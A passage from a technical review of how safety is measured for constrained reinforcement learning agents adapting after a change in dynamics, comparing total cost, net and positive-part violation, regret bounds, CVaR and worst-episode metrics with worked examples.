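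Safe training before the shift can also dilute the rate. Suppose A and B each train for 10,000 episodes at a cost of 20 per episode before the shift, and the experimenter reports a single rate covering those episodes and the first 20 after the shift. Both agents get a rate of about 0.0200. Measuring the rate over a short window that starts at the shift avoids this, and a separate final cost can describe the long run.

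Some studies deliberately leave out the start of training. *CSPO* (2026) excludes the first 30% when it measures how often a method exceeds the limit. This is a sensible way to test whether a method stays safe after a warm-up. Applying the same window to total cost after a shift would omit the first six of the 20 example episodes. A's total would then be 140, compared with 350 for C and 364 for B, so A would go from the highest total to the lowest.

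Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate also can't distinguish large oscillations from a constant cost. An agent with a cost of 25 in every episode would have the same cost rate and total cost as C, and the same final cost over two episodes. Ray and colleagues consider the oscillating run clearly less desirable because it is unstable.

Oscillation is a known problem with Lagrangian methods, among the most common in this field. These methods subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, and they increase the penalty while the measured cost is above the limit and reduce it while the cost is below. The agent can therefore swing between too much caution and too little. Gronauer observed such swings around the limit and found that they were stronger with a different algorithm for adjusting the penalty.

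### Testing the policy after adaptation

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) bases its conclusions on a shared evaluation after training, separate from the training statistics. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests much more often. Its definition of safety requires every policy the agent runs during learning to have an expected cost within the limit, and its experiments estimate that cost from separate test runs at each training episode. Such tests would reveal that agent A's first three policies were unsafe, but they would still estimate each policy's average cost, whereas a total cost records the costs the robot actually incurred.

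When an agent adapts to a new task, the experimenter must also choose which task to test it on. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, ask whether an agent that has learned a new task is still safe on the old one. Their method, SafeAdapt, requires a function that labels each action in each state of the old task as safe or unsafe. It uses these labels to calculate an allowed range for every parameter of the policy network. As long as every parameter stays in its range, the agent's preferred action is safe in every state of the old task. The agent learns the new task as usual, but after each update SafeAdapt moves any parameter outside its range back to the nearest edge.

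Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on small grids. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a lake without falling into holes, and the new task puts the holes in different places. The agent had up to 50,000 steps to adapt. The table gives averages over ten runs on a four-by-four grid:

| Method | Safe paths on the old lake | Success on the new lake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10% | 100% |
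| Elastic weight consolidation | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. No reward can override SafeAdapt's ranges, but they can restrict what the agent learns. On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt succeeded on the new lake in 88% of runs, compared with 100% for the other two methods.

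Anisimov and colleagues report safety scores only for the old task in these experiments, and only reward and success rate for the new one. In Frozen Lake, a fall ends the episode, so a policy that reaches the goal in a test has not fallen into a hole, and its final cost in that test is zero. But the results don't include how many times the agent fell into the new holes while learning where they were. Agents trained with the three methods may have fallen equally often, or some may have fallen much more than others.

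The guarantee doesn't cover those falls either. It holds after every update, so it is much stronger than a test at the end, but it applies only to the old task and to an agent that always takes its preferred action. An agent learning the new task sometimes tries other actions, and its old labels don't include the new holes.

In the other environment, Poisoned Apple, even the final success rate is a poor measure of safety on the new task. The agent earns 1 point for each good apple and loses 1 for each poisoned one, and the episode ends when it has collected all the good ones. Before adaptation, the old policy already had a 100% success rate on the new task, but its reward was −0.04, compared with 0.96 for SafeAdapt after adaptation. The old policy presumably picked up a poisoned apple along the way.

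Anisimov and colleagues' evaluation tests whether the agent can safely return to its old conditions, which a robot that alternates between two warehouses needs to do. To find out how safely the robot learned the second warehouse, an experimenter would need to count its accidents there. In Frozen Lake, this would only require counting the episodes that ended in a hole.

### Counting safe successes

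*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) trains an agent to walk through a simulated maze of one or more rooms, then tests it after the forbidden area changes shape. Each step in a forbidden area has a cost of 1, and the limit is 5 per episode. The change affects the cost but not the dynamics.

Their method, SafeDSR, splits its prediction of future cost into two parts. One part, the successor representation, predicts which features of the maze the agent will encounter if it takes a given action and then follows its policy. The other is a set of weights that gives the cost of each feature. If M(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of future features and w_c is the set of cost weights, the expected future cost is

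$$K(s,a) \approx w_c \cdot M(s,a).$$

When the forbidden area changes, the agent can start by relearning only the weights, because it still moves through the maze the same way. A standard method would have to relearn its whole prediction of future cost.

Girstl and colleagues compare methods by safe goal count, the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal and stays within the limit. Unlike final cost, this count covers all of training. If the three example agents reached a goal in every episode, A would score 17, C would score 10 and B would score zero. Girstl and colleagues prefer the count partly because extreme episodes have little influence on it. This can be a drawback for safety, because an episode with 200 unsafe steps lowers A's score no more than one with 26 would.

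In their two-room maze, the algorithm PCPO finished training with an average cost of 364 per episode, and TRPO-PID finished with zero. Both had a safe goal count of zero, averaged over the middle half of ten runs. By the end, TRPO-PID's agent was no longer reaching the goal, whereas PCPO's was spending hundreds of steps in the forbidden area. This difference would matter a great deal to an engineer, and the final cost shows it.

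Leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs can also change the final cost. In the three-room maze, SafeDSR's final cost was 5.8 over the middle half of the runs but 26.0 over all ten. Both figures are above the limit of 5, although Girstl and colleagues describe the method's average cost in mazes with several rooms as below the limit. SafeDSR still had by far the highest safe goal count in the three-room maze. The comparison may favour SafeDSR somewhat, because they tuned it for this study and used default settings for most of the other methods.

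The adaptation experiment alternates between learning and evaluation, with all networks frozen during evaluation:

| Environment step | Phase |
|---|---|
| 0 | Initial training |
| 500,000 | Evaluation |
| 600,000 | Change of forbidden area, then evaluation |
| 700,000 | Learning the penalty for cost |
| 800,000 | Evaluation |
| 900,000 | Learning with the whole network |
| 1,000,000 | Evaluation |

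The change of forbidden area and the evaluation after it start at the same step, so the schedule includes no environment steps for relearning the cost weights. Girstl and colleagues, however, describe this adaptation as taking a few interactions with the environment. The two later learning phases take 100,000 steps each.

Girstl and colleagues show the agent's paths after each stage and plot its rate of safe goals across the whole schedule. In the hardest case, nearly all of the allowed area becomes forbidden and the forbidden area becomes allowed, but the agent still finds a safe route. This is good evidence that the method can recover from a change that makes the agent's old behaviour almost exactly wrong.

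The paper doesn't report the cost of the adaptation. It argues that comparing costs before and after the change would be misleading, because one forbidden area may be much harder to avoid than another. That is a fair objection to comparing different mazes, but not to comparing two methods that face the same change. Each method's total cost over the 200,000 later learning steps, plus any cost incurred while relearning the weights, would show which method entered the new forbidden area less often while learning to avoid it.

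## Violations measured against the cost limit

Total cost includes every unsafe step, even the 25 per episode that the designer allows. To find out how badly an agent broke its limit, an experimenter can subtract the limit from each episode's cost before adding up. If J_k is the expected cost of the policy that the agent runs in episode *k*, the net violation and the positive-part violation over *K* episodes are

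$$V_{\text{net}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (J_k - d), \qquad V_{+} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\; J_k - d).$$

In the net violation, an episode below the limit offsets one above it. The positive-part violation counts an episode below the limit as zero. Theorists define both sums with the expected cost J_k. Experimenters usually have only the realized costs, so they use C_k instead. For the three example agents, with a limit of 25, the realized costs give:

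| | Excess in episodes over the limit (positive-part violation) | Unused allowance in episodes under the limit | Net violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 305 | 255 | 50 |
| Agent B | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Agent C | 250 | 250 | 0 |

Agent C breaks the limit in 10 of its 20 episodes, each time by 25 unsafe steps, and still has a net violation of zero. Theorists call this cancellation. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) object in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a car that crashes into a wall in one episode doesn't make up for it by driving too carefully in the next.

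Ranking agents by net violation gives the same order as ranking them by total cost, because net violation is total cost minus *Kd*, and *Kd* is the same for every agent that runs for the same number of episodes. Ranking them by positive-part violation instead moves B from second place to first, well ahead of C, and leaves A last.

An agent can also cancel out its net violation by staying below the limit for enough episodes. A's net violation falls by 15 in every episode after the third and is below zero by episode 24. Its positive-part violation is still 305 at that point, and will stay at 305 unless A exceeds the limit again.

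### Expected and realized violations

The theoretical and experimental versions can differ even for a policy that never changes. The earlier policy, which has a cost of 20 in nine episodes out of ten and 70 in the tenth, meets the limit on average, so its positive-part violation in theory is zero. In an experiment, about one episode in ten exceeds the limit by 45, which adds an average of 4.5 per episode to the sum. On average, the experimental version is never smaller than the theoretical one, because episodes below the limit don't offset those above it.

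This makes C's 250 ambiguous. If C switches between a safe policy and an unsafe one, its theoretical positive-part violation is also 250. But if C runs a single policy whose episode costs happened to alternate between 0 and 50, the expected cost may be 25 throughout and the theoretical violation zero. When each policy runs for only one episode, we can't tell from a log of costs which of these happened. For a robot, the realized violation seems the better record because it reflects the individual episodes the robot goes through rather than their average.

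### Regret

Most theory on this subject is about regret, a running total of how far an agent has fallen short of a benchmark. For reward, the benchmark is the return of the best policy that meets the limit. If that policy earns 100 per episode and a learning agent earns 60, 80 and 95 in its first three episodes, its regret is 40 + 20 + 5 = 65. For safety, the benchmark is the cost limit, and the regret is one of the two sums above. Müller and colleagues call the net sum weak regret and the positive-part sum strong regret.

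Theorists prove upper bounds on how fast regret can grow with the number of episodes. Much of the later work builds on Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), who studied agents learning in an unknown CMDP with finitely many states and actions and fixed dynamics. One of their algorithms estimates the CMDP from experience. Before each episode, it uses linear programming to find the best policy under an optimistic version of these estimates, which treats little-tried actions as better than the data suggest so that the agent tries them.

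Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the bound for this algorithm. With N_s states, N_a actions, *H* steps per episode and a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, its reward regret and its positive-part violation both grow no faster than

$$H^2 N_s \sqrt{N_a K},$$

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta also analysed Lagrangian algorithms, whose bounds grow as √K too, but only for net violation.

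Suppose an agent's positive-part violation over K episodes is at most 100√K. The agent may then exceed its limit by a total of 1,000 unsafe steps in the first 100 episodes, 10,000 in the first 10,000, and 100,000 in the first million. The average excess allowed per episode falls from 10 to 1 to 0.1 and approaches zero as K grows, but the total allowed keeps increasing. The bound also doesn't control how the violations are spread across episodes. If each episode has 1,000 steps, two very unsafe episodes could account for all 1,000 excess steps allowed in the first 100 episodes.

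Bounds of this kind are also very loose over short runs. An episode of *H* steps can't exceed its limit by more than *H*, so the bound above is informative only if it is smaller than *HK*, which requires

$$K > H^2 N_s^2 N_a.$$

For a toy problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, this is 3,125 episodes. For 100 states, four actions and 1,000 steps, it is 40 billion. Both figures leave out the constant and the logarithmic factors. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent may do far better, but an engineer can't use them to predict what a robot will do in its first 20 episodes after losing a motor.

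### Removing cancellation

Researchers wanted stronger bounds for Lagrangian methods because most deep safe reinforcement learning uses them. Müller and colleagues explain that the existing bounds are weak partly because the standard algorithm can circle around the best safe policy without settling on it. The average of its policies converges, but the latest policy may not. The usual guarantee therefore covers a mixture, in which the agent picks one of its past policies at random. If agent C alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 50, its mixture has an expected cost of 25 and meets the cost limit.

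*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) used the augmented Lagrangian method because its analysis gives guarantees for the latest policy. Müller and colleagues consider that approach too computationally demanding. Their algorithm keeps the standard method's updates, which take little computation, and reduces its oscillations by rewarding the policy for staying somewhat random and shrinking the penalty slightly at every update.

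Müller and colleagues prove that the algorithm's reward regret and constraint regret, both computed without cancellation, grow no faster than K^0.93, up to other factors. This holds with high probability if the dynamics are fixed, there are finitely many states and actions, and some policy satisfies every constraint by a margin. They describe it as the first such bound for an efficient algorithm of this type.

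The rate is very slow. Halving the average violation that the bound allows takes four times as many episodes under a √K bound, but more than 10,000 times as many under a K^0.93 bound. Müller and colleagues found that their algorithm did better in practice with settings chosen by experiment than with those from the proof, which took many episodes to show any benefit.

Even a slow bound on positive-part violation limits how often the agent can be badly unsafe. If the positive-part violation is V₊, at most V₊/ε episodes can exceed the cost limit by ε or more. With ε = 25, this gives a maximum of 250/25 = 10 episodes for agent C, which matches the actual number, and 12 for agent A, which has only three such episodes. A net violation of zero does not bound the number of these episodes.

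Müller and colleagues also compared their algorithm with the standard one on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made cost and reward conflict, because otherwise the agent could meet the constraint easily and no oscillations would occur. The standard algorithm kept violating its constraint for as long as they ran it, whereas the new one settled on a safe policy. On the same runs, the standard algorithm did better on weak regret, which lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, but worse on strong regret, which does not.

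The comparison used five runs per algorithm and the best of six settings for each, on a problem far smaller than any robotics problem. But it shows that cancellation can happen in an actual learning run. Raising the learning rate made the standard algorithm oscillate faster, but the swings stayed as large.

### Learning without any violation

A positive-part bound still permits some violations. Müller and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable without further assumptions, because an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment can't identify an unsafe action before trying it.

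Yu and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a strictly safe baseline policy whose expected cost, d_b, is known. Under this assumption, their algorithm, DOPE+, keeps the expected cost of every episode within the limit with high probability. It estimates the cost of each action in each state and adds two safety margins, one for error in the estimated costs and another for error in the estimated dynamics. If the margins are large enough, a policy that meets the limit with both added also meets it in reality. The margins shrink as the agent gathers data, which gradually allows more rewarding policies.

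The agent pays for this in reward. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, the reward regret of DOPE+ is at most

$$\frac{H^{2.5}\, N_s \sqrt{N_a K}}{d - d_b}.$$

With a limit of 25, the bound for a baseline with an expected cost of 24 is five times as high as the bound for a baseline with an expected cost of 20. The bound also depends on the margins. An earlier algorithm, DOPE, used wider margins, and its bound is higher by a factor of √H, or about 32 for episodes of 1,000 steps.

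"No violation" here refers to expected cost. The policy that has a cost of 70 in about one episode in ten would satisfy the guarantee, even though about one robot in ten would have 70 unsafe steps in its first episode.

After a shift, the agent may have no safe baseline, and even if it has one, it would need to know that baseline's cost under the new dynamics. This is easy for some constraints. The simulated Ant can always lie still at zero cost, whichever legs have failed, but a robot that loses a motor halfway down a flight of stairs may have no such option. DOPE+ also assumes that the dynamics never change, so if it kept its old data after a shift, its safety margins would be too narrow. It would have to discard that data at the right moment, and the proof doesn't cover how to identify that moment.

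### Bounds when the dynamics change

The simplest way to extend a √K bound to a changing environment is to start again after each change. Suppose *K* episodes fall into *L* segments of equal length, with fixed conditions in each, and the agent forgets everything at the start of a segment. If its violation over *n* episodes is at most c√n, its violation over all the segments is at most

$$L \cdot c\sqrt{K/L} = c\sqrt{LK}.$$

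Over 10,000 episodes, the bound is 100c if conditions never change, 200c for four segments of equal length and 1,000c for a hundred. Equal lengths are the worst case for a given *L* because unequal lengths give a smaller sum.

If *L* stays fixed as the run gets longer, the average violation still falls to zero. But if conditions change every *m* episodes, then L = K/m and the bound becomes cK/√m, which permits an average violation of c/√m per episode however long the robot runs. A robot that faces a new fault every month doesn't benefit from the vanishing average that a √K bound guarantees over a long run, because each fault starts a new short run.

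The derivation also assumes that the agent knows when each change occurs. Theorists usually avoid this assumption by limiting the total amount of change. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a variation budget as the sum of the distances between successive versions of the environment. The corresponding measure of reward is dynamic regret, which compares the agent at every moment with the best policy for the current conditions.

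*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves a limit on what any algorithm can achieve under such a budget. The proof concerns linear bandits, a simpler problem in which the agent chooses among options whose average rewards depend linearly on unknown parameters. An adversary divides *T* rounds into equal blocks and picks new parameters for each block. The agent loses an amount of order √n in a block of *n* rounds, and adding up the blocks gives the same √(LT) as above. With a variation budget of *B*, the adversary can afford blocks as short as about (T/B)^(2/3) rounds. The total loss is then of order

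$$B^{1/3}\, T^{2/3},$$

ignoring the number of parameters. This is a result about reward rather than safety, but it gives an idea of how much a changing environment costs even without a constraint.

In *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, Ding and Lavaei (2022) present what they describe as the first provably efficient method for CMDPs whose dynamics, reward and constraint can all change. The method is Lagrangian and restarts its estimates on a fixed schedule, so it doesn't have to detect changes.

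Their bounds use two measures of variation. One adds up the changes in dynamics, reward and constraint from each episode to the next, and the other adds up the changes in the best policy. Neither determines the other, since a tiny change in reward may make a different route the best one. The agent must know both totals, or upper limits on them, in advance. This seems unrealistic for an unexpected fault, but the requirement is milder if conditions change only in sudden jumps. Both totals are then at most of order *H* times the number of jumps, so a designer who can say that no more than three motors will fail could supply a limit.

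The agent needs to know something about the constraint as well. In one version, it knows how much the constraint and the dynamics can vary within each period between restarts. In the other, it knows a margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint in every episode. The bounds grow with *K* as follows:

| Type of problem | What the agent knows about the constraint | Reward regret | Constraint violation |
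|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Variation within each period | K^(2/3) to K^(3/4) | K^(5/6) to K^(3/4) |
| Finitely many states | Margin | K^(2/3) | K^(2/3) |
| Linear model | Either | K^(3/4) | K^(3/4) |

In the first row, the designer chooses between the two ends of the range, and lowering the bound on regret raises the bound on violation. Every bound also includes the cube root of a combination of the two variation measures. For *L* segments, the bound in the second row grows roughly as L^(1/3)K^(2/3), which is larger than √(LK) by a factor of (K/L)^(1/6). With 2,500 episodes per segment, that factor is about 3.7. It only roughly indicates how much an agent loses by not knowing when the changes happen, because the two bounds also differ in other ways.

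All the violations in this table are net. Ding and Lavaei do take a positive part, but of the whole sum:

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} (J_k - d)\Big).$$

Agent C would score zero on this measure and A would score 50. (Their constraint keeps a useful quantity above a threshold, so the signs here are reversed to match this report's notation.) They justify the measure with supply chains and energy systems, where the goal is to balance supply and demand over time. That is reasonable for a warehouse, which can store a surplus. However, their introduction also motivates the work with collision avoidance in self-driving cars, where avoiding collisions at some times doesn't make up for a collision at another.

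*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (2023) removes the need to know the variation budget. For linear problems, both regret and violation then grow as K^(7/8), or as K^(3/4) with a method based on convex optimization. Halving the average violation takes 256 times as many episodes at the first rate and 16 times as many at the second. The paper also obtains zero violation for sufficiently long runs by making the constraint slightly stricter. This presumably relies on cancellation, because a stricter constraint can't prevent violations in the first few episodes, before the agent has learned which policies satisfy it.

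### The cost figure of merit

Experimenters can compute a positive-part sum without any of these assumptions. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, introduced one that they call the cost figure of merit:

$$C_{\text{FOM}} = \sum_{i} \max(0,\; \hat{J}_i - d).$$

The sum runs over the learning iterations, so it includes violations throughout training. The term Ĵ_i is the mean episode cost in iteration *i*, estimated from the training data.

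Stooke and colleagues used it to test a remedy for oscillating costs. The standard Lagrangian method updates its penalty λ by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_i - d)\big),$$

where η is a learning rate. Apart from the floor at zero, λ is just the net violation so far, multiplied by η. If agent A followed this rule and updated after every episode, its penalty would climb to 305η after three episodes and then fall by 15η in each later one, so that it would still be 50η after episode 20. The agent stays under pressure from old violations long after it has become safe. Once the penalty has drained away, its cost can rise above the limit again before the penalty has time to build up. Stooke and colleagues added a term proportional to the current excess, which responds at once in both directions, and in some experiments a term that reacts to rising costs before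 they reach the limit.

They ran the method in Safety Gym with a range of learning rates and four runs per setting. In one task, the four-legged Doggo had to reach goals among hazards with a cost limit of 50. The proportional term gave combinations of high final return and low figure of merit that the standard method didn't reach at any learning rate. It also lowered the figure of merit on three other tasks for learning rates below 0.1. At higher learning rates, the standard method responded quickly enough to keep violations low without the proportional term, but its penalty swung between extremes and the agent got a lower return.

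These agents learned from scratch in an environment that didn't change, so the results say little about recovery from a shift. The same sum would work with a window that starts at the shift, as long as readers know how many episodes go into each iteration. Averaging within an iteration brings cancellation back on a small scale. If the example agents' costs were averaged over two episodes at a time, the figure of merit would be:

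| | One episode per iteration | Two episodes per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 305 | 145 |
| Agent B | 20 | 10 |
| Agent C | 250 | 0 |

C's figure goes from nearly as bad as A's to perfect. B's figure halves only because the sum has half as many terms, so figures from studies with different batch sizes are not comparable. Summing over individual episodes avoids both problems, but it counts ordinary variation around the limit as violation.

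### Harm below the limit

Stooke and colleagues justify trading some violation for reward by noting that a limit may already include a safety margin. The opposite worry is that costs below the limit are still harmful, which is why Ray and colleagues preferred to count every unsafe step. Each episode's cost consists of the part within the limit and the excess, so the total cost splits in the same way:

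| | Unsafe steps within the limit | Excess | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 245 | 305 | 550 |
| Agent B | 500 | 20 | 520 |
| Agent C | 250 | 250 | 500 |

B has by far the smallest excess, but twice as many unsafe steps within the limit as either of the others. If the limit marks a physical threshold, such as the amount of heat a motor can shed between episodes, those 500 steps may do no damage, and B is clearly the best of the three. If each unsafe step carries a small risk to a passer-by, B is barely safer than A over these 20 episodes, although positive-part violation makes it look fifteen times as safe.

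Positive-part violation is also sensitive to the exact limit. Raising the limit from 25 to 26 lowers B's violation from 20 to zero, while A's falls only from 305 to 302 and C's from 250 to 240. If a designer picked 25 because it is a round number, the difference between 20 and zero means little.

The disagreement does not matter for the most serious harms. Ray and colleagues write that a robot should never injure people while it explores. A designer who takes this literally would set the limit for injuries at zero, which makes the positive-part violation equal to the total cost. The choice between them matters only when the designer tolerates some unsafe steps.

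## Worst episodes and prolonged violations

A positive-part violation of 250 can come from ten episodes that each exceed the limit by 25, as agent C's do, or from a single episode with 275 unsafe steps. If 200 unsafe steps in one episode are enough to wreck the robot, this is the most important difference between the two agents. The sum doesn't show how the violations were spread over the run.

### The costliest episodes

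Worst-episode cost is the highest cost of any single episode in the accounting window. An experimenter can also count the episodes over the limit, or calculate the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean cost of the worst stated fraction of episodes. For *n* episodes, with their costs sorted so that C₍₁₎ is the lowest and C₍ₙ₎ the highest, these are

$$W = \max_k C_k, \qquad N_d = \#\{k : C_k > d\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=n-\alpha n+1}^{n} C_{(i)},$$

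where α is the fraction and αn is a whole number. With 20 episodes and α = 0.1, CVaR is the mean of the two costliest.

| | Worst-episode cost | Episodes over the limit | CVaR of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 200 | 3 | 160 |
| Agent B | 26 | 20 | 26 |
| Agent C | 50 | 10 | 50 |

The count ranks B worst, although B never exceeds the limit by more than one unsafe step. Worst-episode cost ignores how many episodes exceed the limit, so an agent with a cost of 200 in all 20 episodes would score the same as A. The two measures work better together, since "three episodes over the limit, the worst at 200" describes A's bad start quite well.

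CVaR lies between the mean and the maximum. For these runs, it equals the worst-episode cost when α is 5% and the mean when α is 100%. The choice of α can change the ranking. When α is 50%, which covers the worst half of the episodes, A's CVaR is 45 and C's is 50, so C looks worse.

A percentile is simpler, but it ignores how bad the episodes beyond it are. A's 80th percentile is 10, which misses all three of its unsafe episodes. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to run without falling and counted each fall as a violation. The aim was to avoid policies with a low average cost that occasionally produce an episode with a very high cost, so the paper reported upper percentiles of episode cost. It used the 95th percentile for one robot but switched to the 80th for the other because the 95th stayed near one. If a fall ends the episode, the cost is either 0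 or 1, and these percentiles show only whether more than 5% or 20% of episodes included a fall. The share of episodes with a fall would be more informative and wouldn't require choosing a percentile.

Episodes with equal costs cause a problem for CVaR too. Some papers define it as the mean of all outcomes at or beyond a percentile. Suppose one episode out of 20 has a cost of 100 and the rest have 10. The 90th percentile is then 10, every episode is at or above it, and this definition gives the overall mean, 14.5. The two costliest episodes have a mean of 55. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* avoids the problem with the definition

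$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where F_C⁻¹(u) is the lowest cost that at least a share *u* of episodes do not exceed. For the 20 episodes, it gives 55.

The same paper tested the final policies of five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, running each policy for 100 episodes. On three tasks, the mean cost of the ten worst episodes (the CVaR) was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, but on one task CPO had a mean cost of 19, which is within the limit, and a CVaR of 139.

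On a box-pushing task, a method called OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204. Ten episodes at 204 add up to 2,040, while a mean of 20 over 100 episodes gives a total of about 2,000. Allowing for rounding, the ten costliest episodes therefore account for practically all of the cost, and someone who watched a single episode would probably have seen a safe robot. (It would not have been a useful one, because its mean return was about zero.)

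These tests measured fixed policies, whose tail risk continues for as long as the robot uses them. CVaR over an adaptation period measures a policy that is still changing. A's CVaR of 160 comes entirely from its first two episodes after the shift, and is weak evidence of what A will do in episode 21.

### Different meanings of "worst case"

Worst-episode cost is the maximum over the episodes of one run. But learning is partly random, so experimenters usually repeat the run with different random seeds, and some runs go much worse than others. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) use CVaR to measure three separate risks: a sharp drop in performance during a run, a bad run, and a bad episode under a fixed policy.

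Averaging over runs before taking the maximum can hide the worst episodes, so the maximum has to be taken within each run first. Suppose each of ten runs has one episode with a cost of 200, at a different point each time, and a cost of 10 in every other episode. The average learning curve never rises above 29, although the worst-episode cost is 200 in every run.

*Safe on Average* calls a method safe only if the CVaR is within the limit for every seed, so the result depends on the worst run. On a simulated two-legged robot, OQ-SAC had an average CVaR of 10.7 over five seeds but failed the test because one seed had 28.3. The other methods had only three seeds, which makes the test easier to pass. Three of OQ-SAC's five seeds, chosen at random, would have had a 40% chance of passing.

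"Worst case" can also refer to the environment. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require a policy to satisfy its constraint in every environment in a set 𝒫. For a cost limit, this means

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, p) \le d.$$

J is an average, so a policy can meet the limit on J and still exceed it in individual episodes. *TCRL* (2026) uses "worst case" to mean the highest cost that bounded disturbances to the agent's observations could cause. It trains a network to estimate this cost, so its worst case is a prediction, whereas a worst-episode cost is taken from the log. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* tests its policies in a separate set of altered environments. The worst result from such a test is observed, but it covers only the environments in the set.

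*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) comes close to measuring the worst episode after a shift. It reports the largest cost recorded while policies trained under altered dynamics continue training under the true dynamics. But each recorded cost is an average over 128 episodes, so the largest one identifies the worst policy of the run and could miss a single disastrous episode. If 127 episodes had a cost of 10 and one had a cost of 1,000, the average would be only 17.7.

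| Quantity | Maximum over | Average over |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-episode cost | Episodes in a run | Nothing |
| Largest CVaR in *Safe on Average* | Seeds | The ten costliest of 100 episodes |
| Largest cost in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* | Stages of training | 128 episodes |
| Robust constraint of Wang and colleagues | Environments in a set | All possible episodes |

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee that holds "with high probability". That probability is over the randomness of learning, so a 95% guarantee doesn't mean that 95% of episodes stay within the limit.

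### How the number of episodes changes the maximum

The worst-episode cost can only stay the same or rise as a run gets longer. If a violation has probability *p* in each episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* episodes is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A violation with a 1% chance of occurring in each episode has about an 18% chance of occurring at least once in 20 episodes, and about an 87% chance in 200. An experimenter needs 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

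Suppose a fixed policy has a cost of 10 in 99% of episodes and 500 in the other 1%. Its expected cost is 14.9, which is within the limit. The cost of its worst episode averages 99 in runs of 20 episodes and 434 in runs of 200. Comparing the worst episodes of two agents is therefore fair only if both ran for the same number of episodes.

CVaR does not climb in this way, but a short run gives a poor estimate of it. For this policy, the true CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes is 59. In 82% of 20-episode runs, the costly event doesn't occur and the estimate is 10. In all the others, the estimate is at least 255. Even with 100 episodes, as in the tests in *Safe on Average*, an event this rare would be absent from about 37% of tests.

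### What zero violations can establish

If an agent completes *n* episodes without a violation, the probability of a violation may still be well above zero. The upper 95% limit on that probability is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication use this rule for samples of more than 30 patients. Twenty episodes are too few for the approximation, but the exact limit is about 14%. After 200 clean episodes, the limit is about 1.5%.

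Showing that a serious failure is rare takes much longer. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. By the same kind of calculation, a robot would need about 30,000 episodes without a failure to show that it fails in fewer than one in 10,000. At 20 seconds per episode, that is almost a week of continuous running.

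All of this requires the probability to stay constant and the episodes to be independent, and neither assumption can be relied on while an agent is adapting. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that common models of road tests make the same assumptions about each mile driven.

The probability of a violation changes because the policy changes. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of a violation in the first episode after a shift, and the chance halves with each episode after that. About 65% of its runs would have no violation in 200 episodes. An experimenter who saw one of these runs and applied the rule would conclude that the risk was at most 1.5% per episode, although it was 20% in the first. The last 190 or so episodes carry almost no risk and provide no information about the risk in the first few.

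Episodes are not independent, because consecutive ones share a policy. Suppose an agent runs ten episodes between updates, and each update has a 1% chance of producing a policy that violates the limit in all ten. Each episode still has a 1% chance of a violation, as before. But 200 episodes involve only 20 policies, so the chance of at least one violation is 18% instead of 87%. If no violation occurs, the upper bound on the violation probability is 14% rather than 1.5%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for this kind of dependence when analyzing confidence in a self-driving car, which depends on both the number of observed failures and whether some were consecutive.

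*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* offers a possible defence of a constant rate. If fixed safety systems catch most failures, changes in the part that learns may hardly affect the overall rate. This might apply to a robot with a hard-wired speed limiter. However, according to the paper, a change in a vehicle can alter how many failures its safety system catches.

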